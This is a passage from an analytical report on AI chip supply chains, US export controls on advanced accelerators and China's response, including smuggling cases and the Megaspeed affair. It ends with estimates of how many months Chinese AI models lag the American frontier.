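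Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light. After ten mirrors, only about 3% is left (0.7^10), so the source has to be extremely bright. A powerful laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light.

Two German companies make key parts of ASML's EUV machines: Trumpf makes the laser and Zeiss makes the mirrors. The light source comes from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013. Low and colleagues count 5,100 suppliers to ASML and more than 100,000 components in each EUV machine. A competitor with ASML's full drawings would still have to find or create companies able to make the parts.

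EUV lithography took decades to develop. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history, traces the first EUV images to Japan in the mid-1980s. According to a Czech opinion article, *Čína staví vlastní litografy, bez nichž nevznikne žádný čip* (Lidovky.cz, 2026), ASML delivered its first production EUV machine in 2013, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV only in 2019. In 2012, when the project was consuming money without visible results, Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised ASML €1.38 billion for research and paid another €3.85 billion for 23% of the company. They needed ASML to succeed because it was their only likely supplier, and their investment made a second supplier even less likely.

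Analysts disagree about how quickly China can catch up. China had a working EUV prototype by the end of 2025, built partly from older ASML components with the help of former ASML engineers, and wants to make working chips with it in 2028. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects a "pre-commercial" Chinese EUV machine by 2030. Low and colleagues forecast commercial-scale production, a much harder goal, using ASML's history as their starting point. A Chinese team knows that EUV works and can avoid some of ASML's dead ends, but it can't buy from many of ASML's suppliers.

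### When concentration becomes power

A supplier with a large market share is a chokepoint only if buyers have few other suppliers and need a long time to create new ones, and if a government has the legal authority to stop the sales. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence* that states gain power from a network when they have jurisdiction over its central companies. Stockpiles also matter, because a buyer with six months of supplies who needs a year to find another source would face a shortage for only six months.

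ASML meets all the conditions. The Dutch government licenses its exports, and Washington has influence over them because the machines contain American technology. Xataka's *ASML construyó uno de los monopolios más valiosos del mundo* (2026) reports that ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The two governments also have some power over the DUV machines that Chinese factories already own, because these will gradually fail without ASML's engineers and spare parts. But Chinese customers made up 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, so further restrictions would be expensive. They could also backfire. In CNA's *China’s home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo argues that withdrawing ASML's engineers would give China's own DUV machines "a huge shot in the arm", because factories would have to start using them.

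TSMC has few competitors and would take years to replace, but Taiwan's government can't easily use that dependence against a great power. TSMC needs American software and machines, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. Taiwan restricted chip exports to South Africa in September 2025 in a dispute over the status of its office there, but suspended the restrictions within days. In practice, the US government has more say than Taiwan's over who may buy TSMC's AI chips. China could cut off everyone's supply by blockading the island, though it would lose the chips that Chinese companies still buy there.

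The memory makers are a chokepoint for HBM but much less so for ordinary memory. China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) had 9% of the world market for DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Rhodium Group estimates that CXMT is two to three years behind in ordinary DRAM. CXMT hasn't yet proved that it can mass-produce HBM. The United States bans HBM sales to China. South Korea has more reason to be cautious about such a ban, since Samsung and SK hynix both have large factories in China.

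China's power over minerals is in some ways the simplest, because one government controls nearly all the refining. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets needed for motors in chipmaking machines, robots and electric cars. In October 2025 Beijing announced that foreign companies would need a licence to trade magnets or products containing them, even between two other countries, if the rare earths dysprosium or terbium from China made up at least 0.1% of the contents. Rhodium Group doubts that China could enforce this widely but thinks a few well-chosen cases might be enough.

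China also dominates the production of some metals that are not rare earths. It produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which goes into the optical fibre that connects servers in data centres. Beijing banned exports of germanium, gallium and antimony to the United States in December 2024. But metals are easier to reroute than lithography machines, and Reuters found in 2025 that antimony was still reaching American buyers through Thailand and Mexico.

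Each side has used its power to weaken the other's restrictions. In May 2025 Washington stopped American companies from selling EDA software to China without a licence, then lifted the restriction in July after Beijing agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. China suspended its October 2025 rare-earth rules for a year under a trade truce and later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban on germanium, gallium and antimony exports is suspended until 27 January. China still requires export licences and forbids sales to the American military.

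Even ASML depends on Chinese materials. In July 2026, after new European sanctions, China banned rare-earth exports to 14 European companies. One was a German company that makes coating materials for ASML, according to kdwalmsley's *Chip Wars Update*, a personal newsletter and therefore a weak source. Bloomberg did report in October that the EU was about to lift sanctions on a Chinese company to save an ASML supplier, presumably the German company.

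China may now have the stronger bargaining position, because it can still threaten to restore the rules it has suspended, while the Netherlands has already withheld its EUV machines and can't threaten to withhold them again. China's advantage should shrink as new mines open, but few will open before the 2030s.

### What is scarce, and who gets it

The scarcest part limits how many accelerators the industry can finish. For Blackwell, the number is:

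`min(dies / 2, HBM stacks / 8, packaging slots)`

Suppose each Nvidia accelerator needs two dies and eight memory stacks. If TSMC has two million working dies and can package a million accelerators, but the memory makers deliver only six million stacks, Nvidia can finish 750,000 accelerators, and half a million dies have to wait.

Memory chips are in short supply partly because HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. When manufacturers switch to HBM, they make less memory for phones and laptops. Data centres have also driven up demand for flash storage. Micron expects the memory shortage to last beyond 2027, as 김 (2026) reports in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*.

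Long contracts determine who gets the memory. SK hynix has promised at least half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to 14 large customers, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026* (2026), and the flash maker SanDisk has sold about two-thirds of its 2028 shipments to eight customers. In October 2025, OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK hynix, with a target of up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. Samsung makes only 650,000 to 700,000 a month, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). A start-up can't make commitments like these, so it usually rents accelerators from a cloud company that may also be its competitor.

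TSMC has to choose which customers get its packaging capacity. DIGITIMES expects customers to need an average of 180,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites estimates that put capacity at about 106,000 a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027, though other estimates differ. New equipment can take eight months to arrive. TSMC may charge customers up to 25% more for chips beyond their original allocation, which favours companies that predicted their needs correctly or can afford the higher price.

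Nvidia remains the largest customer for CoWoS, but others are gaining. DIGITIMES expects Broadcom and MediaTek, which help Google make its own accelerators, to need 393,000 wafers in 2027, about as many as Nvidia is adding that year. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amazon has also obtained more of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity. A laboratory that can use Google's or Amazon's chips is less exposed to Nvidia's decisions, but it still competes for space in the same TSMC factories. Intel's rival packaging could provide some relief. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) puts its likely capacity at the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month in 2027. Wafers finished at TSMC's Arizona factory still have to be flown to Taiwan for packaging.

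American companies also need sites with enough power to run the accelerators. Waiting lists for grid connections are long, and turbines and transformers are scarce. A company with a connected site can therefore use its chips sooner than a richer rival without one. While xAI waited for more grid power in Memphis, it ran gas turbines next to its data centre.

China, by contrast, is likely to be short of chips rather than electricity. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice the American figure. Huawei's servers need about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so that electricity would support only as much computing as 110 gigawatts of Nvidia's equipment. Even that is far more than China is likely to have chips for.

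### Pax Silica

The United States launched the Pax Silica coalition in December 2025 to make these supply chains less dependent on China. The coalition is based on a declaration, which Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* says is not binding as a treaty would be. Members say they will reduce "coercive dependencies", invest together in minerals, chips and energy, and protect sensitive technology. The declaration doesn't oblige them to adopt American export controls or buy minerals from each other.

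The Pax Silica consortium had 24 members by mid-2026. They include Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which hold parts of the chip supply chain, as well as Australia, India, the United Kingdom, the EU, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Taiwan, the most important chipmaking economy, endorsed the consortium's declaration in a joint statement with the United States but did not sign it.

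Ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026 (reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). The declaration proposes five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security. The Netherlands, which has the clearest chokepoint, did not sign.

Pax Silica has produced few concrete results. Sentinel Assam's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* lists a $50 million aid package for a logistics platform in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University and a planned industrial zone in the Philippines. None of these refines rare earths or makes memory chips. The Philippine zone would cover 1,620 hectares, but the two governments had not signed the agreement by mid-November. Head Topics' *SCRAP Pax Silica Coalition Opposes US-Led Tech Initiative in Manila* reports that an indigenous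 Aeta community there has been ordered to leave its ancestral land by December, and that more than 500 academics have signed a statement against the project.

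## Export controls on computing power and China's response

An export control legally requires a company to get a government licence before sending a good, software or know-how abroad. The United States applies many of its export controls to companies in other countries, whether or not their governments have agreed to adopt them. For example, TSMC needs an American licence to send certain chips from Taiwan to China, although neither the factory nor the customer is American.

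### How American law reaches a Taiwanese chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes US export control rules and grants licences. It controls goods in the United States and American goods abroad. Its foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods made abroad with certain American software, technology or machines. For example, a Chinese start-up might design an accelerator and order it from TSMC. TSMC checks the design with American software and etches the wafers with American machines, so the chip counts as a direct product of American technology. If the chip is also powerful enough to be on BIS's control list, TSMC must apply for a licence before shipping it to China.

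TSMC has good reason to comply, because BIS could cut it off from the machines and software it needs. BIS first used the rule on a large scale against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei that September.

American export rules still apply to a controlled chip after it is sold, even when a foreign company builds it into a server (National Law Review, 2026). A Malaysian data centre that passes the server on to another company may therefore need a licence too.

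### Four years of changing limits

BIS introduced the first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. It measures a chip's power as total processing performance (TPP):

`TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation`

Nvidia's A100 performs up to 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 624 by 8 gives its total processing performance (TPP), 4,992. The first US export rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by selling China versions of the A100 and later the H100, called the A800 and H800, with slower connections between chips but the same speed at AI arithmetic. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

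BIS closed this gap in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS replaced the test of connection speed with one of performance density (TPP divided by die area). Without the density test, a company could split a powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed under the TPP limit. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were getting chips through third countries.

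Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit just below the new limits. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, which makes it poor for training, but it reads memory faster than an H100. Memory speed matters for inference because the chip has to fetch weights from memory for every token it generates. The table uses Nvidia's specifications for its own chips and SemiAnalysis's estimates for Huawei's.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Sales to China |
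|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | Licence required since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 3.4 | No licence required until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | No licence required until April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | BIS has judged applications case by case since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8.0 | BIS normally refuses |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 12,500 | 3.2 | Chinese product |

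In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought more foreign-made chipmaking equipment under American export controls. A month later, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with easier terms for 18 favoured countries and limits on how many chips many other countries could buy. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, which formally remained in place for another 18 months.

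US policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. In April the administration required a licence for it without a grace period, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of chips that had no other buyers, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). In July the administration promised licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

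That December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, in return for 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming it would deny licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The conditions include proof of sufficient supply in the United States, testing by an American third party and checks on remote users (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Reuters reported that Beijing had provisionally allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s. Yet in November 2026 Nvidia still assumed no data-centre sales to China in its forecast.

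### The rule of November 2026

BIS confirmed in May 2026 that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries, wherever they are, need a licence to buy advanced chips. The subsidiaries could still rent access to the chips, however. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier BIS advice that the rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

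The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reverses much of this. It took effect on 19 November, and the public has 60 days to comment. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same limit applies to customers headquartered in Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

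Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the arithmetic.) The limit in H100s is therefore:

`1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip`

`12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips`

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar limit of about 750 chips, from TechCrunch. For the newer B200, the limit is about 330 chips, which would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

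DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which would have taken about five months on 760 H800s, chips with the same total processing performance (TPP) as H100s. A Chinese laboratory can therefore still rent enough computing power for research or a modest model, but a company competing at the frontier in 2026 needs many times more.

The limit covers a single data centre or a group of "linked" ones that share work. A customer could presumably rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites. That would work for answering users' questions but not for a large training run, in which the chips must constantly exchange updates.

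A data centre can also break the rule with chips it already owns if it starts renting too many of them to a Chinese customer. Data centres that were already doing so must obtain a licence within 90 days, or by 17 February 2027. According to National Law Review, exporters are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and their owners. Recommender systems, which choose the videos and products that users see, are exempt if the company files a notice with BIS and uses the chips for nothing else. Outsiders will find it difficult to verify that the chips have no other use, since the same chips can train a language model.

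The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies don't need a licence if they report their shipments monthly, which gives Amazon or Microsoft an advantage over a Malaysian cloud company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

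Another part of the new rule deals with chip factories. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC die inside a Huawei accelerator, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million such dies. BIS responded in January 2025 by telling factories to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. When the chip's designer is from China or certain other countries, the new rule removes two ways for the factory to show that the chip is not restricted.

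A court may strike down the new rule's section on rented computing. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS has framed the rule as a control on chips and servers, which the law clearly lets it regulate, but a cloud company could argue that the rule really regulates a service.

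### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies have often stocked up on chips when they expected tighter rules. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly for delivery in 2024. BIS banned the export of those chips to China two months later, before Nvidia could deliver most of them. Delivered chips can run for years, so a control takes time to have its full effect. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on chips that Nvidia had been free to sell to China until late 2023, though many commentators took R1 as proof that the controls had failed.

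Smugglers typically order servers through a company in a third country and then send them on to China. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) describes a fairly small case. A month later the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, and in March 2026 it charged three people over a scheme that allegedly involved about $2.5 billion of servers.

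These cases include only the smuggling that investigators discovered. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly. Even if all 140,000 chips were H100s, they would make up less than 1% of the world's AI computing capacity. But that is about as much computing power as Huawei could add in 2025, when a US official put its output at no more than 200,000 AI chips.

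Some smuggled chips are very recent. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that B300s, a faster version of the B200, turned up in a data centre used by state-owned China Telecom.

A Chinese laboratory could legally rent thousands of the newest chips in Malaysia or Singapore, as long as the chips stayed there. In early November 2026, shortly before BIS acted, Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese customers. A large operator could meet that condition and still supply Chinese customers with far more than the new limit of 12,000,000 TPP.

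### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to tell legal renting from smuggling. In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips and questioned whether some had gone to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. A later article on Crypto News Navigator, a weak source, cites customs records showing that Megaspeed had imported 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion by November 2025. The article says that this was many more chips than the company appeared to be using, but also that it rented capacity to Alibaba, which the rules then allowed. Even if all 136,000 were H100s, they would amount to about 180 times the new limit.

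US investigators had been interested in Megaspeed since 2024. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), quoting a government statement, reports that the investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list a month later. Soon afterwards Nvidia stopped publishing its sales to Singapore, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Is Back at Nvidia. Major Investigations Still Surround Him*. Singapore's police questioned Megaspeed's controlling shareholder, Alice Huang, but the authorities found too little evidence to show she had committed a crime. The Tribune's *Scandal-hit Jensen Huang quits as Nvidia CEO* adds that the authorities barred her from returning.

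The case became a political crisis in October 2026, when the *New York Times* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), and that US intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing. Reuters could not verify the claim, and China called it groundless, according to UA.News' *US adds chip company Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. That day the attorney general said the Justice Department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a spy, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026).

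BIS released the rule on rented computing four days after the resignation. Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring Huang back, then reinstated him on 23 November. *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO* (Ma, 2026) reports that the board had heard from senior US officials and was confident he posed no national-security risk. Also on 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, its first additions in more than a year. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* notes that a listing does not prove a crime. One of the seven is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, which called its inclusion a mistake.

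Nvidia has since added compliance posts and told cloud companies outside the United States to use software that checks where its chips are. IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold.

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In his written testimony, he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Members of two House committees thought the testimony of Nvidia's general counsel contradicted Huang's (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas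 over possible smuggling but does not regard the company as a target. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and nobody has yet shown publicly how many of its chips, if any, reached China.

### Huawei's chips and Beijing's buying rules

Beijing has responded to the controls by pushing companies to buy Chinese chips. In 2025 it told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's China-only models, and it barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money. Some local governments cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips, which are less efficient.

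Huawei's main accelerator, the Ascend 910C, has about 80% of an H100's TPP and a third of a B200's. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them and can do about 1.7 times as much computation as Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips, but SemiAnalysis estimates that it uses almost four times as much power.

Huawei's chips also trail Nvidia's by more in practice than their hardware specifications suggest. Most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips, and engineers have to adapt it to run on Huawei's. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips, ran into repeated technical problems and went back to Nvidia for training. It kept Huawei's chips for inference, which is easier to move to different hardware.

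Huawei can't make enough chips because SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines and China makes little high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), these would equal about 470,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 3% of Stanford HAI's estimate of the world's existing computing capacity. The next chip in Huawei's published plans, the Ascend 950, has a lower TPP than the 910C but supports number formats that newer AI models use.

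### Do the controls work?

Supporters argue that controls delay China's progress, because a laboratory with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and serves fewer customers. They predicted that China would end up with much less computing power than the United States, and it has. In March 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the large AI computing clusters Epoch could identify, and China about 15%. Epoch's data covered only 10% to 20% of the world total and may have missed undisclosed Chinese clusters.

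Chinese developers confirm they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Justin Lin, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American laboratories could put far more into research. He gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. DeepSeek's trouble supplying V4 in April 2026 is also consistent with a chip shortage.

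The controls don't explain the whole shortage, because Chinese companies also invest much less than American ones. But some Chinese companies paid smugglers' prices for chips or rented them abroad, so they would probably have bought many more if they could.

Opponents argue that the controls encourage China to build its own chips and use them more efficiently. Huang made this case in May 2025, in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025), and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. By October he put it at zero. A ban on sales reduces the seller's share, so these figures measure the controls' effect on Nvidia but not on the progress of Chinese AI.

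There is better evidence that the controls helped Huawei find customers. Beijing had wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, but Chinese laboratories preferred Nvidia's chips, so they had little reason to spend months adapting their software to Huawei's until the controls took effect. The prediction about efficiency has also partly come true. DeepSeek, for instance, wrote software to get around the H800's slow connections. But American laboratories can adopt published techniques like this and run them on many more chips, so efficiency helps Chinese companies keep up more than it helps them overtake.

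Two other warnings have not come true so far. Critics of the controls expected the loss of Chinese sales to leave American chipmakers with less money for research, but Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, to $115.8 billion. They also expected Huawei to take over foreign markets, but it has exported few AI chips, partly because it can't meet demand at home. BIS has also warned since May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere may break American rules.

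The best Chinese models still trail the frontier by months, a smaller gap than many supporters of export controls hoped a chip shortage would create. Borrowed methods, distillation and rented chips helped Chinese laboratories, and changes in US policy gave them chances to buy hardware.

The decision to allow H200 sales to China was partly an attempt to slow Huawei by keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's chips. But 400,000 H200s would have about 85% of the total processing performance (TPP) of all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026. Beijing promotes Chinese chips whether or not Nvidia's are available, so selling H200s would probably help Chinese laboratories much more than it hurt Huawei.

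## How large the leads are and how long they last

In July 2026, analysts put Kimi K3 anywhere from a few weeks to six months behind the best American models. They disagreed partly because they looked at different abilities and partly because they used different methods to convert test scores into months.

### Gaps in points and in months

The simplest way to state a gap is to subtract the follower's score from the leader's on the same day. The alternative is the lag, the time since the leader first reached the follower's present score:

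`gap = L(today) − F(today)`

`lag = today − first date on which L ≥ F(today)`

L is the best score any leading model has reached by a given date, and F is the follower's best score.

Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). In early September 2026 the leader scored 167, so a follower at 155.6 was 11.4 points behind. The first model above 155.6 in Epoch AI's table is OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, so the follower was about seven months behind.

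Scores jump with each release, so a follower's model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader's. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, describes three ways to measure the lag despite this. The first, used in the example, counts from the release of the first leading model that scored above the follower, which makes the lag look short. The second counts from the last leading model that scored below the follower, which makes it look long. In the example, that model was GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December, and the lag becomes nearly nine months. The third, which scaling01 prefers, fits a smooth line through each group's best models and measures the time between the lines.

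A common shortcut is to divide the gap by the frontier's average pace. At about 15 points a year, a gap of 11.4 points also comes to roughly nine months. The first method gives only seven months because the frontier moved faster than usual between February and September.

The measured lag also depends on when the analyst measures it. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases something better, so measuring on release day gives the shortest lag. A company that is five months behind at each release, and releases a better model every four months, is seven months behind on average.

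The gap in points and the lag in months can also change separately. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, 6.1 points below the leader at the time. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. Kimi's lag was still five months, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 the previous November.

### What the evaluators found

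The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows its method from school testing. It treats models as students and test problems as exam questions, then estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every problem. The chance that a model solves a problem is:

`p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))`

CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a problem by ten. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the problems that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

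Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found Zhipu's new model comparable to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. UK AISI, which tested only cyber tasks, found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. But it did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. UK AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models.

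The most recent measurements are Epoch AI's, collected in *Open-weight models*. One uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture to test whether models can reason about what they see. The table gives the main estimates. The months for GLM-5.2 in CAISI's row are calculated from the models' release dates.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 3 months on average |
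| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
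| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's averages of four and seven months are compatible because the first covers only early 2026, while the second goes back to 2023, when followers were much slower. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML set of machine-learning puzzles, found that Meta's largest Llama 3 model took more than a year to match GPT-4. The averages also compare different groups of models, since Chinese and open-weight models only partly overlap.

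In late 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months, from the three to six that Mozilla estimated for open-weight models in September. According to the article, new limits on rented chips and defences against distillation are likely to slow Chinese laboratories. It also cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed releases because it can get fewer accelerators. But nine months is a projection, and nobody has yet measured a lag that large for the newest Chinese models.

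### Why the estimates for one model can differ so much

Kimi K3 did best on the most visible tests. The day after its release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, which produces the parts of a website that visitors see. The result came from Arena, which ranks models largely by users' votes. K3 trailed only those two models on the index published by Artificial Analysis, a testing company. Fable 5 had come out in June, so K3 lagged by about a month on that index. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

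A week later, the British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI published a less favorable result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Another test involved exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the best American models did so 20 times on average. The institutes did not use these scores to estimate how many months K3 was behind. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz weighed the evidence as a whole and put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

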